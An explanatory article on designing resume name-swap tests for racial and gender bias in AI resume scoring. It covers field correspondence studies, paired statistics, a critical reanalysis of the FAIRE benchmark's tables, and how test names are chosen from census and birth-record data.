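# How tests for racial and gender bias in AI resume scoring are designed, and what their results show

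## What is a resume perturbation test, and where does the design come from?

A resume perturbation test checks whether a hiring tool responds to signs of an applicant's race or gender. The tester changes one such sign in a resume and compares the tool's output before and after. Suppose a language model scores a resume for an office job under the name Emily Walsh and gives it 82 out of 100. The tester changes only the name, to Lakisha Washington, and the model gives it 79. The three-point difference comes either from the name or from the small amount of randomness in the model's output.

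In this example, the name is the cue, the detail that signals race or gender. A club, language or hobby can also be a cue. The base resume is the resume before the tester adds a cue. One pair of scores proves very little, so testers repeat the swap over many base resumes and average the results.

Language models have several uses in hiring, and Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, warn that talk of a single "AI match score" hides how different these are. For searching, software turns each resume and the job advertisement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, and ranks the resumes by how close their numbers are to the advertisement's. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe this kind of ranking as the core of modern matching systems in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application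 Tracking Systems*. For scoring, a model reads the resume beside the job description and returns a verdict, which according to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) may be shortlist or reject, a category from 1 to 5, a number from 0 to 100, or a choice between two resumes. A model can also write a short summary of the candidate for a recruiter or a second model to work from, and Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) test models in that role in *Bias in the Tails*.

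Estimates of how common AI is in hiring vary. Education Week (2026) cites an industry report in which nearly a third of recruiters use AI. In the survey covered by CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, nearly eight in ten hiring managers reported some use at their companies, and the most common single task was screening or ranking resumes, at 35%. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* (2026) and found that they tended to use automation early, for tasks such as scoring and ranking CVs, before any direct contact with a person.

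### Correspondence studies

The design is decades older than language models. Economists wanted to know whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently by race. Survey data could not answer this question because surveys don't record everything employers see about applicants. Some researchers sent trained pairs of actors, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for the same jobs. Critics objected that no two people match in everything an employer might notice, and that actors who know the study's purpose may produce the result they expect, even without meaning to.

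In a correspondence study, researchers send employers matched fictitious applications instead of actors and compare the replies. British researchers were doing this by 1970, though some of the early British studies gave minority and majority applicants different schooling, so the applications were not fully matched. Most later work copies an American study, Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service.

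They began with real resumes from two job-search websites, removed names and contact details, and swapped schools and employers between the two cities so that the resumes stayed realistic but didn't match any real person. They sorted the resumes into a higher-quality and a lower-quality pool. They sent four resumes to most advertisements, two from each pool, and randomly chose which resume in each pair got a distinctively Black name and which got a distinctively White one. The names came from Massachusetts birth records. The outcome they measured was the callback, a phone message or e-mail inviting the applicant to interview.

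Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 resumes with White names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names. The gap is 3.2 percentage points, or 50% of the lower rate. A White-named applicant had to answer about 10 advertisements to get one callback, and a Black-named applicant about 15. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a White name raised the callback rate as much as about eight more years of experience. Better credentials did not close the gap. Moving from the lower-quality to the higher-quality pool raised the callback rate by 2.29 points for White names and by 0.51 points for Black names, and the increase for Black names is small enough to be chance.

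Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), scaled the method up. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers, aiming for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. A job was to receive eight applications in four pairs, with a Black name on one member of each pair and a White name on the other. Employers contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants within 30 days and 23.0% of the Black-named ones. After adjustment for the other details that the researchers had varied, such as age and sex, the gap was 2.05 points, about 9% of the Black contact rate. (Later papers do not always carry this number over intact. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, quote it as 1.6 points.)

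Much of the difference between the 50% in the 2004 study and the 9% in the newer one is arithmetic rather than a decline in discrimination. Employers contacted nearly three times as large a share of applicants in the newer study, so a gap of similar size in percentage points is a much smaller fraction of the total. The two studies also sampled different employers, and very large companies may discriminate less than others.

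The averages also hide differences between companies. Kline and colleagues estimated that the fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was almost zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A tester who reports only an average over many jobs can miss such differences, whether managers or a model make the decisions.

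### What changes when a model is the judge

A field researcher can send an employer a given resume under only one name, because the employer would notice if the identical document arrived from someone else. The researcher therefore never learns how one manager would have answered the same resume under both names. Instead, the researcher assigns names at random and compares the average replies to the two groups of resumes. This works, but it takes thousands of applications and, in the 2004 study, took most of a year.

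A tester can have a model score the same resume under as many names as they like. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They ran the resulting 6,408 applications through eight models. Nghiem and colleagues collected 982,656 resume summaries.

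A model also carries nothing over from one trial to the next, provided the tester starts a fresh conversation for each resume. Field studies have to assume this independence. *Audits as Evidence* (2019), a formal treatment of correspondence studies, states explicitly that the reply to one application must not depend on the names on the others sent to the same job. This assumption might well fail when a manager has eight applications to consider. It holds for a model that sees one resume at a time, but the problem returns when a tester puts several candidates into one prompt (the written instructions and material that the model receives).

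Scores also provide more information than callbacks. In the 2004 study, 83% of the advertisements produced no callback for any applicant, so researchers couldn't tell how those employers ranked the applicants. A score from 0 to 100 can show a difference even when the resume would be rejected either way.

Repetition does not remove all the noise. Gao and colleagues set their models to always choose the most probable next word and treated each answer as fixed. Nghiem and colleagues used a similar setting but ran every version twice, because the systems that run modern models do not always return the same text for the same input.

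Tests on models are also further removed from real hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan measured how employers with real vacancies responded to resumes. A model test usually measures how a model responds to a prompt the researchers wrote, which may not be one that any employer uses. As far as Gaebler and colleagues knew, the school district whose applications they used did not screen applicants with algorithms.

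### The paired difference

Since the tester has both scores for each resume, the natural quantity to compute is the difference within each resume. Write $s_i(A)$ for the score of resume $i$ with cue A, say a White-sounding name, and $s_i(B)$ for its score with cue B, a Black-sounding name. Then

$$d_i = s_i(A) - s_i(B), \qquad \bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

where $n$ is the number of base resumes. The average $\bar{d}$ is the score gap. It is positive when the model favours cue A and negative when it favours cue B. Here is the calculation for four invented resumes, the first of them the one from the opening example:

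| Base resume | Score with cue A | Score with cue B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 79 | +3 |
| 2 | 64 | 65 | −1 |
| 3 | 91 | 87 | +4 |
| 4 | 47 | 45 | +2 |
| Average | 71 | 69 | +2 |

The score gap is 2 points in favour of cue A. The same formula covers yes-or-no decisions if a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and the gap is then a difference in callback rates. Gao and colleagues, for instance, ran 24,024 pairs through GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. In 953 pairs only the White-named candidate got a yes and in 443 only the Black-named one did, which gives (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. (Newer models in the same test showed no gap or one in the other direction.)

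Four resumes are too few to give a reliable average. The standard error measures how much the average would typically change if the tester repeated the test with a new sample of similar resumes. It depends on how much the individual differences vary and how many there are. For the differences in the table, it is about 1.1 points.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, built by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. With only four resumes the range is wide, from about −1.4 to 5.4, so the data are compatible with no effect and even with a small preference for cue B. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the cue made no difference. Here it is about 0.16, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant only when the p-value is below 0.05. With 400 resumes and the same average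 and spread of differences, the standard error would be about 0.11 and the interval roughly 1.8 to 2.2.

Published field results can be interpreted the same way. The 2022 study found a racial gap of 2.05 points, with a standard error of 0.17, which gives an interval of about 1.7 to 2.4. In the 2004 study, the overall p-value was below 0.0001. But among women's applications for sales jobs, callback rates for the two groups were 8.37% and 6.83%, with about 500 resumes per group. The p-value was 0.35, meaning that a gap of that size would often occur by chance in a sample that small.

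Pairing makes the model version of the test so sensitive. The four resumes differ in quality, with scores from the 40s to the 90s, and subtracting one score from the other within each resume removes that variation. If the tester had treated the eight scores as those of eight unrelated applicants, the gap would still be 2 points, but the standard error would be over 13.

### What the gap is an effect of

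Because the tester changed only the cue, an average difference clearly larger than the noise is an effect of the cue. That effect is specific to the model, prompt and resumes tested. Gaebler and colleagues found that the models they tested rated women and minority applicants moderately higher, noted that other researchers had found the reverse, and concluded that auditors need to test each application of a model separately.

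Whether to call it the effect of race is more contested. Bertrand and Mullainathan conceded in a footnote that their results were, strictly, about how racially distinctive a name sounds. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook that uses their experiment as an example, distinguishes perceived race, which an experimenter can manipulate, from actual race, whose effect may differ. In a field experiment, Kline and colleagues could not detect any difference in contact rates between first names within the same race and sex, which is some evidence that employers were responding to the group and not to the particular name. A tester would have to check separately whether this holds for a model.

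In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) makes the deeper objection that holding everything else equal is a choice about which question to ask, not a requirement of credible causal inference. Researchers can also ask how a decision-maker responds to a typical Black applicant and a typical White applicant, letting neighbourhood, schooling and other associated traits differ as they do in society. The answers to the two questions can differ. Reanalysing an experiment on political candidates, Leavitt found that Hispanic voters preferred a Hispanic candidate when associated traits varied with ethnicity, but found no preference when those traits were held equal.

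A perturbation test that changes only the name on a resume measures whether the name affects the score when all else is equal. A result of zero therefore doesn't rule out bias based on other details in the resume. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a tool that deletes names and pronouns before scoring, which would pass a name-swap test perfectly. But when they removed names and pronouns from their own applications, the models could still accurately infer the applicants' race and gender from what was left.

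## How does one benchmark, FAIRE, build and score its test?

FAIRE (Fairness Assessment In Resume Evaluation) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test material that anyone can use to compare models. Wen, Patil and colleagues built it (*FAIRE*, 2025) to measure whether language models score a resume differently when it carries signs of race or gender. They tested five models, all released in 2024: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. Newer models have replaced all five, so the results don't describe current models. FAIRE is still a good test to work through because Wen and colleagues published their prompts and an average score for every model, group and occupation. Anyone can use these to redo the arithmetic, which reveals a problem with the comparison and several errors in the tables.

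### The resumes and the edits

FAIRE covers ten occupations: human resources, IT, teaching, business development, healthcare, agriculture, sales, cooking, finance and engineering. Its base resumes appear to come from a public collection whose 24 job categories include all ten. According to Baselight's *Resume Dataset*, that collection holds 2,484 example resumes from the website livecareer.com. What looks like a copy of it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, contains resumes that open with a job title instead of a name, so FAIRE's base resumes were probably anonymous. However, one resume in the copy includes a personal web address with a name in it. The job labels are also loose, with an e-commerce supervisor filed under agriculture.

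The sample also seems small. In eight of the ten occupations, every reported average is a multiple of 0.02. Averaging 50 whole-number scores would produce that pattern, for instance five scores for each of ten resumes. If so, raising one resume's score on one criterion by one point would raise the occupation's average by 0.02.

Wen and colleagues edited resumes in two ways. The name edit adds a name to the resume and changes nothing else. Their examples are Eniola Yeboah (Black), Aponi Acothley (Native American), Ryan Wang (Asian), Gianna Ortiz (Hispanic) and Benjamin Brown (White). These names differ in gender and apparent national origin as well as race.

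The activity edit changes a description of the applicant's experience. For example, one base resume mentions "supporting students in STEM fields", and the edited versions specify Black, Asian, Hispanic, Native American or White students. This is a less direct cue than a name, since people can support students of another race. A line about supporting White students is also more unusual on a resume than the others.

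The gender test also has a name version and an activity version. Wen and colleagues report the results of each in a separate table, so readers can tell the effect of names from the effect of activities.

### The prompts

In the scoring test, the model reads one job description and one resume, then scores the resume from 1 to 5 on five criteria: relevance to the role, significance of the experience, relevance of the skills, achievements, and "Cultural Fit & Personal Traits". The prompt defines every score on each scale. For relevance to the role, 1 means no relevance and 5 means the experience matches the job perfectly.

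The detailed tables give a single figure per occupation, evidently the average of the five criteria, so they don't show which scores changed. If the average rises by 0.37, the model may have raised all five scores by 0.37, or it may have raised one by 1.85 and left the other four alone. This would matter for the last criterion, which covers the candidate's background and fit with the company's culture. A model could plausibly change that score in response to an ethnic cue without changing how it rates the candidate's skills.

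In the ranking test, the model ranks five resumes at once to test for racial bias, or two to test for gender bias. The race prompt explicitly states that "each resume has a different race label" and tells the model to answer with a list of races from best to worst. Few employers would ask a hiring tool to do this, and an odd ranking may reflect the request more than anything in the resumes.

With two resumes, the average rank converts directly into a win rate. A group that comes first in a share $p$ of the comparisons has an average rank of

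$$1 \cdot p + 2 \cdot (1 - p) = 2 - p.$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the two genders average ranks of 1.11 and 1.89, so one gender won 89% of the comparisons. Yet its scores for men's and women's versions differed by an average of only 0.06 points when names indicated gender and 0.09 when activities did. When a model must choose a winner, a small preference can decide nearly every comparison.

### What the scores show

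Averaging the ten occupations in the detailed tables gives the changes from the base resume below, for the two models with the largest movements.

| Cue | GPT-4o, activity | GPT-4o, name | Llama 3.3, activity | Llama 3.3, name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | +0.37 | +0.04 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Black | +0.07 | +0.08 | −0.32 | −0.30 |
| Hispanic | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| Native American | +0.01 | +0.11 | +0.01 | −0.25 |
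| White | +0.06 | +0.07 | −0.38 | −0.01 |

GPT-4o responded most clearly to Asian activities, which raised its average score by 0.37, with increases in every occupation, from 0.20 in finance to 0.60 in agriculture. Asian names raised the average by only 0.04, less than White names did. A tester who used only names would have found no advantage for Asian applicants, even though adding activities to the same base resumes produced a large one in the same model.

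Llama's scores fell by 0.32 when the resume mentioned supporting Black students, a drop with a p-value of 0.004 in Wen and colleagues' significance test. They fell by 0.38 when the resume mentioned supporting White students, so the first drop alone doesn't show bias against Black applicants.

### Why the unaltered resume misleads

An edited resume differs from the base resume in two ways. It carries a group's cue, and it has been edited at all: it now has a name where there was none, or a line about ethnicity where there was none. Write $\bar{s}(0)$ for the average score of the base resumes, $e$ for the effect of making this kind of edit for any group, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ for what the particular group adds. Then

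$$\bar{s}(A) - \bar{s}(0) = e + g_A, \qquad \bar{s}(B) - \bar{s}(0) = e + g_B.$$

Either difference alone mixes the two effects. Subtracting one from the other removes $e$ and the base resume, and leaves

$$\bar{s}(A) - \bar{s}(B) = g_A - g_B,$$

which is the score gap between the groups. For Llama's activity scores, White minus Black is −0.06, a small gap in favour of the resumes that mention Black students. (This assumes that $e$ is the same for both groups, which is doubtful when one of the edited sentences is much more unusual than the other.)

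Some evidence about the size of $e$ comes from *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), which tested edits with no demographic content. Chen and Xiao invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and rewrote each resume in four ways that kept the facts the same: with redundant summaries, as paragraphs instead of bullet points, in more polished prose, and with the kind of disorder that appears when software extracts text from a file. Models scored each resume separately, and Chen and Xiao then compared the scores of pairs of candidates. Depending on the model, the rewriting changed which candidate scored higher in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, counting changes to or from a tie. The models were small, with 8 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) or fewer, and the rewrites were much heavier than adding a name.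 The result therefore can't be used to estimate $e$ in FAIRE, but it makes zero a poor assumption.

In *Beyond the Name* (2026), the same two researchers, Chen and Xiao, tested a situation closer to FAIRE's. They wrote 20 base resumes for professional jobs in Sydney and added a section on community involvement, activities and interests. Some versions of the section pointed to an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, and one pointed to no group. Nine models then had to choose between each resume with the section and the same resume without it.

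The models tended to choose the resume with more in it. They picked the resume with the added section over the one without it 58.8% to 63.4% of the time when the section pointed to a group, and 64.8% of the time when it was neutral. Comparing only with the resume without the section would therefore make every group seem to have an advantage. When the models instead scored each resume from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared minority versions with Anglo versions directly, any common difference was below 0.13 points.

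A comparison with the base resume shows whether the model's behaviour changes when any cue appears, which is a different question from whether groups differ from one another. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) separate the two in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, which reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and sorted their measures into families. A pairwise comparison tests whether groups differ from one another. A background comparison tests whether a group differs from a reference, which can be the unedited text (here, the base resume), all the test material, or a privileged group.

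*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) audited eight AI platforms with matched fictitious resumes and found that some marked candidates down merely for including demographic signals. Such a tool would penalise applicants who mention a cultural association, whichever group it serves, and a tester who only compared groups with each other could miss this. Employers might well want to know about such a penalty, but it is not evidence that the tool prefers one group to another.

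The simplest remedy is to leave out the base resume when comparing groups. Gao and colleagues used no nameless version in their calculation. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they drew four pairs of candidate profiles, and the profiles in a pair differed only in having a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. A tester who also wants to measure $e$ can add a neutral edit of the same length, such as a line about supporting local students, as Chen and Xiao did with their neutral section.

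FAIRE's published scores allow the direct comparison, even though Wen and colleagues' tests don't make it. These are the White minus Black gaps, averaged over the ten occupations:

| Model | Activities | Names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.06 | +0.29 |

Nine of the ten gaps are at most 0.06 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and they go in both directions. Wen and colleagues concluded that every model shows some bias, and that its size and direction vary considerably. For four of the five models, the direct comparison of Black and White applicants supports a weaker claim, that any average gap was very small. Direct comparison does support the finding that GPT-4o prefers Asian activities. It scored resumes with those activities 0.31 points higher than resumes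 with White activities, and scored them higher in all ten occupations.

The exception is Llama's response to names. Black names lowered its average score by 0.30, while White names barely lowered it, so the comparison with the base resume and the direct comparison agree. This is the strongest sign of bias against Black applicants in FAIRE's scores.

However, there is reason to be careful with it, because Llama's scores fall into two distinct patterns, with nothing in between. In seven of its ten sets of race scores (five groups, each tested with names and with activities), the average fell by 0.66 to 0.90 points for sales jobs and by 0.65 to 0.80 for engineering, while IT hardly moved. In the other three sets, sales scores rose slightly and engineering scores barely changed. Race does not explain which pattern appears, because the large falls occurred with Native American names but not activities,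 and with White and Hispanic activities but not names.

A model biased against certain groups would be unlikely to produce this pattern. A difference in how the researchers ran the batches, such as a changed setting or prompt, would fit the pattern better, though the tables don't show whether this happened. Someone would have to rerun the name test with all the groups in the same batch before attributing the 0.29 gap to Llama.

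### What the significance tests compare

Wen and colleagues tested their results with paired t-tests. Such a test divides an average difference by its standard error, and a result far from zero is unlikely to be chance. Here each pair consists of a group's average in one occupation and the base resumes' average in the same occupation. With ten occupations there are ten differences, and

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d / \sqrt{10}},$$

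where $\bar{d}$ is their average and $s_d$ their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. For Asian activities and GPT-4o, the average is 0.369 and the standard deviation 0.140. The standard error is 0.044, and $t$ is about 8.3, as Wen and colleagues report. With ten pairs, $t$ has to be above 2.26 or below −2.26 for the p-value to be under 0.05.

FAIRE averages the resume scores in each occupation first, so it tests whether a change is consistent across kinds of job. This is sensible, but averaging reduces all the scores to ten numbers and discards the pairing of individual resumes that makes model tests so sensitive. A model could sharply raise the scores of a few resumes in each occupation and sharply lower others, and the averages would not show it.

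The choice of reference is a bigger problem than the small number of pairs, because each p-value compares one group with the reference, not with the other group. GPT-4o's scores rose significantly with both White names ($p = 0.013$) and Black names ($p = 0.046$), but the direct gap between the two groups was 0.002 points. Men's names also raised its average score by 0.08 and women's names by 0.10, both significantly, but these p-values don't test whether the model treats men and women differently.

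The reverse can happen too. Two groups might each differ from the base resume by too little to reach significance, one upward and one downward, and still differ significantly from each other. Testing the group differences directly avoids both problems. For Llama's names, a t-test on the ten White minus Black differences gives a p-value of about 0.02. For its activities, the p-value is about 0.01, in favour of the resumes with Black activities, where Wen and colleagues' tests flagged significant falls for both groups. (They ran 70 such tests in all, so some low p-values would turn up by chance.)

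### Errors in the published tables

Several figures in the paper cannot be right as printed. One error is in the gender rankings, where each model ranks two resumes first and second, so the two average ranks must add up to 3. They do for four of the models, but GPT-4o's are 1.50 and 1.15, which would mean that one gender won 50% of the comparisons and the other 85%. At least one of them must be wrong, but it isn't clear which. Changing the 1.15 to 1.50 would mean GPT-4o had no gender preference, while changing the 1.50 to 1.85 would mean it had a strong one.

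FAIRE reports identical scores for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o in all ten occupations, for both men's and women's names. The scores are close to GPT-4o's base scores and well below GPT-4o-mini's, so they probably belong to GPT-4o. The error affects the analysis as well as the printed scores, because the t-tests reported for GPT-4o-mini can be reproduced from the copied numbers. Those tests show highly significant falls from the base scores, of 0.19 points for men and 0.18 for women. If the scores do belong to GPT-4o, these falls only show that GPT-4o gives lower scores than GPT-4o-mini, and FAIRE has no usable result on how men's and women's names affect GPT-4o-mini's scores.

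A similar copying error seems to have affected GPT-4o's scores for men's activities. The first six of the ten scores exactly match its scores for men's names. The printed scores average 0.03 points above the base resumes, which gives a $t$ of about 0.6, but Wen and colleagues report a significant fall, with a $t$ of −2.5. The women's row has no such problem, and its reported $t$ of 0.478 follows from the printed scores. The test for men was probably run on the correct scores, which are missing from the table.

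The base scores also contain errors. A model's base scores should be the same in every table, since the base resumes carry no cue. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's base scores in the table for racial names differ from those in the other three detailed tables, where they match Claude 3.5 Haiku's to the second decimal in all ten occupations. Two models are unlikely to match that closely, so Haiku's scores have probably replaced Sonnet's in those three tables.

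The choice of base scores changes a main result. Compared with the suspect base scores, Sonnet's average fell significantly with all five groups' activities, by 0.09 to 0.12 points. Compared with the base scores from the name table, it fell by only 0.03 to 0.05 points, and none of the drops is significant. The direct comparison between groups is unaffected because the base scores cancel out.

Llama's base scores also change between tables. Its average for sales jobs is 4.28 in three tables and 4.66 in the table for men's and women's activities. No other model's scores match the 4.66, so the difference may come from a separate run. If so, an occupation's average for identical resumes can move by 0.38 points between runs, as much as Llama's largest average drop for any group.

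The paper's summary table doesn't match the detailed tables either, so the averages above come from the detailed tables, where readers can at least check one number against another. The preprint's public record lists one version, submitted on 2 April 2025, and no correction. Wen and colleagues announced a public repository for the code and data. The individual scores from each run would settle most of these questions, including which numbers belong to which model and whether Llama's two patterns came from different batches.

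## How are names chosen from population data, and what do they signal?

A name works as a racial cue only if the model associates it with one group more than another. Testers therefore start from records of which names people in each group have. These records cover different populations, and some don't include race.

| Source | People covered | Names | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth certificates | Babies born in one place and period | First names | Yes |
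| New York City baby names | Babies born in the city | First names | Mother's, in four groups |
| Social Security baby names | US babies, by year of birth | First names | No |
| Census surname tables | Whole US population | Surnames | Yes |
| Census first-name tables, 2020 | Whole US population | First names | Yes |
| Voter files | Registered voters | Full names | In some states |
| Mortgage records | Mortgage applicants | First names | Yes |

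Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth records from 1974 to 1979. People born in those years were in their twenties when the fictitious applications went out, so the names suited applicants early in their careers.

The Social Security Administration's files are much larger, but each line holds only a name, a sex and a number of births, according to *US Baby Names*. Testers therefore have to get the racial association from another source. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models make hiring, lending and medical decisions, took its Hispanic names from Social Security and Census lists. The Census lists give ethnicity for surnames, but someone had to judge which of the Social Security first names were Hispanic.

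In April 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau released its first data on first names since 1990, including counts by race (U.S. Census Bureau, *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, 2026). The full tables (U.S. Census Bureau, *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, 2026) cover 53,615 first names and 156,621 surnames, each held by at least 100 people. They are probably the best starting point for a new US test, though they combine people of all ages and don't show which first names go with which surnames. FAIRE, published a year earlier, could not use them.

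Voter files show full names, and North Carolina and several other southern states also ask voters for their race when they register. In 2023, Rosenman, Olivella and Imai published name tables based on voter files, and in 2018 Tzioumis published a list of first names from mortgage applications. Both kinds of record cover adults, so they are closer to the pool of job applicants than birth records are, but mortgage applicants are likely to be better off than average. Nghiem and colleagues took 40 first names for each of eight groups from lists based on voter and mortgage data, then added common surnames from the 2010 Census that had strong racial associations.

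### From a name to a probable race

Two percentages link a name to a group: the share of the name's bearers who belong to the group, and the share of the group who have the name. In the 2020 Census, 91% of people named Garcia were Hispanic, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026). But only a small share of Hispanic people are named Garcia, since the group's ten most common surnames together cover 14.2% of it.

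The most common names in a racial group are easily confused with names whose bearers mostly belong to that group. An early version of AP's *Asian surnames have been the fastest-growing in the US* gave names such as Washington and Yoder as examples of the first kind, but they are examples of the second. Schneider's later version of the story carries a note saying that it had misinterpreted the data and that the paragraphs containing the error had been deleted.

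A tester wants to know how strongly a name suggests a group, which is the first percentage. Birth records give the second. Bayes' rule converts one into the other, using the size of each group. Write $P(n \mid B)$ for the share of Black people with name $n$, $P(n \mid W)$ for the share of White people with it, and $P(B)$ and $P(W)$ for the two groups' shares of the population. If only these two groups are counted, the probability that someone with the name is Black is

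$$P(B \mid n) = \frac{P(n \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(n \mid B)\,P(B) + P(n \mid W)\,P(W)}.$$

Suppose parents give a name to 1 in 1,000 Black children and 1 in 20,000 White children, and the population is 13% Black and 60% White. Then

$$P(B \mid n) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.13}{0.001 \times 0.13 + 0.00005 \times 0.60} = \frac{0.00013}{0.00016} \approx 81\%.$$

If 5% of the applicants for a particular job are Black and 80% are White, the probability that an applicant with the name is Black falls to 0.00005 / 0.00009, or about 56%, even though the name is still 20 times as common among Black people. An employer who knew the applicant pool would have much less reason to infer the applicant's race from the name.

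The same rule can be written with odds, which makes it easier to see what each part contributes:

$$\frac{P(B \mid n)}{P(W \mid n)} = \frac{P(n \mid B)}{P(n \mid W)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(W)}.$$

The first ratio on the right describes the name and the second describes the population. In the example, the name's ratio is 20 in both cases, but the odds are 4.3 to 1 in the general population and 1.25 to 1 in the applicant pool.

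A name has to be far more distinctive to signal that someone belongs to a small group. The 2020 Census counted about 85 times as many non-Hispanic White people as non-Hispanic Native Americans, so a name would have to be about 85 times as common among Native Americans as among White people for someone with that name to be equally likely to belong to either group.

These probabilities describe what a reader with perfect population statistics should conclude from a name. People don't know these statistics, and a model learns its associations from text, where a name may appear in very different proportions than in the population. Testers therefore also need to check which race and gender people or models associate with each name.

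### How testers choose the names

Researchers first decide how distinctive a name must be. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for names with the highest ratio of frequency in one racial group to frequency in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name, and dropped some, such as Maurice and Jerome, that were distinctively Black in birth records but that respondents did not associate with Black people.

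A strict threshold selects names that signal a group clearly but are less typical of its members. Most Black Americans don't have a name like Lakisha, so a test that uses such names doesn't measure how a model treats a Black applicant whose name is common in every group.

Names should also be about equally common, because an unfamiliar name may itself affect the model's score. Matching them is hard because groups differ in how concentrated their names are. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 50 surnames cover a quarter of the Black population, while it takes 334 to cover a quarter of the White population. Concentration also differs by gender. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, about 16% of men have one of the ten most common male names, but a little under 8% of women have one of the ten most common female names. Matching a man's and a woman's name by rank would therefore usually make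 the woman's name rarer.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether models treat Chilean surnames associated with the elite differently from common ones. Because elite surnames are often unusual, the study added ten rare surnames with no class association to check whether rarity itself affected scores. One model, Qwen 3.7 Max, gave lower scores whenever it could see a surname, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. Comparing only the rare surnames with a nameless version would therefore have been misleading, as it was with FAIRE's base resumes.

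Names can signal age as well as race because they go in and out of fashion. The U.S. Census Bureau compared the most common first names among babies born in 2020 with those of the whole population that year and found little overlap. A name popular among newborns can look odd on the resume of someone with 15 years of experience. If one group's names became popular more recently than the other's, the tester has varied apparent age along with race.

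A surname can strengthen the cue. In the 2010 Census, more than 87% of people named Washington were Black and almost 98% of people named Yoder were White, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017) noted. If first names and surnames were independent within each group, a tester could simply multiply their ratios:

$$\frac{P(B \mid f, s)}{P(W \mid f, s)} = \frac{P(f \mid B)}{P(f \mid W)} \times \frac{P(s \mid B)}{P(s \mid W)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(W)},$$

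where $f$ is the first name and $s$ the surname. They aren't fully independent, since families choose first names with their surname and heritage in mind, but the formula is a useful approximation. To keep gender separate, Nghiem and colleagues gave men and women of the same racial group the same surname. Morla and colleagues did much the same, so their list includes both Jamal Washington and Lakisha Washington.

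Finally, the tester has to decide how many names to use. With one name per group, anything unusual about that name affects the result. Morla and colleagues used five names for each combination of race and gender, 30 in all, and repeated their analysis with each name left out in turn. Nghiem and colleagues used 40 first names per group. Using more names makes the average less dependent on any one of them, although the standard error then has to account for the names being a sample.

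### FAIRE's names

Wen and colleagues write that FAIRE's names come from "New York Census data" and therefore accurately reflect real population distributions. Their link leads to New York City's baby-name file, not a census. NYC OpenData describes the file as a record of civil birth registrations, and it can't support most of what FAIRE needed from it.

Healy's *nyc_babynames_df* documents a copy of the file that covers births from 2011 to 2021. The oldest of those children were 13 or 14 when FAIRE appeared in April 2025. The file has only first names, so FAIRE's surnames must have come from another source. This is a serious gap for an applicant like Ryan Wang, whose surname provides nearly all of the ethnic signal.

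The file sorts names by the mother's ethnicity into four groups: Asian and Pacific Islander, Black, Hispanic, and White. It has no Native American group, yet FAIRE tests for bias against Native Americans. A high rank within a group doesn't show that a name is distinctive of that group, because the same name may rank high in all four. A tester could use the counts to calculate ratios between groups, but the file omits any name with fewer than ten babies in a given year, sex and ethnic group. If a name appears for Black mothers but not for White mothers, the White count could be anything from zero to nine.

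The sample names that Wen and colleagues print, one for each racial group, have further problems. The White example is Benjamin Brown. Brown is the fourth most common surname in the country, and 55% of people with the name in 2020 were White and 35% were Black, according to *How Common Is the Last Name Brown?*, which reproduces Census figures. Dividing the number of Browns in each group by the group's size shows that about 1.2% of Black Americans and 0.4% of White Americans have the name. Because the surname is three times as common among Black Americans, it makes an applicant more likely to be Black than the population figures alone would suggest.

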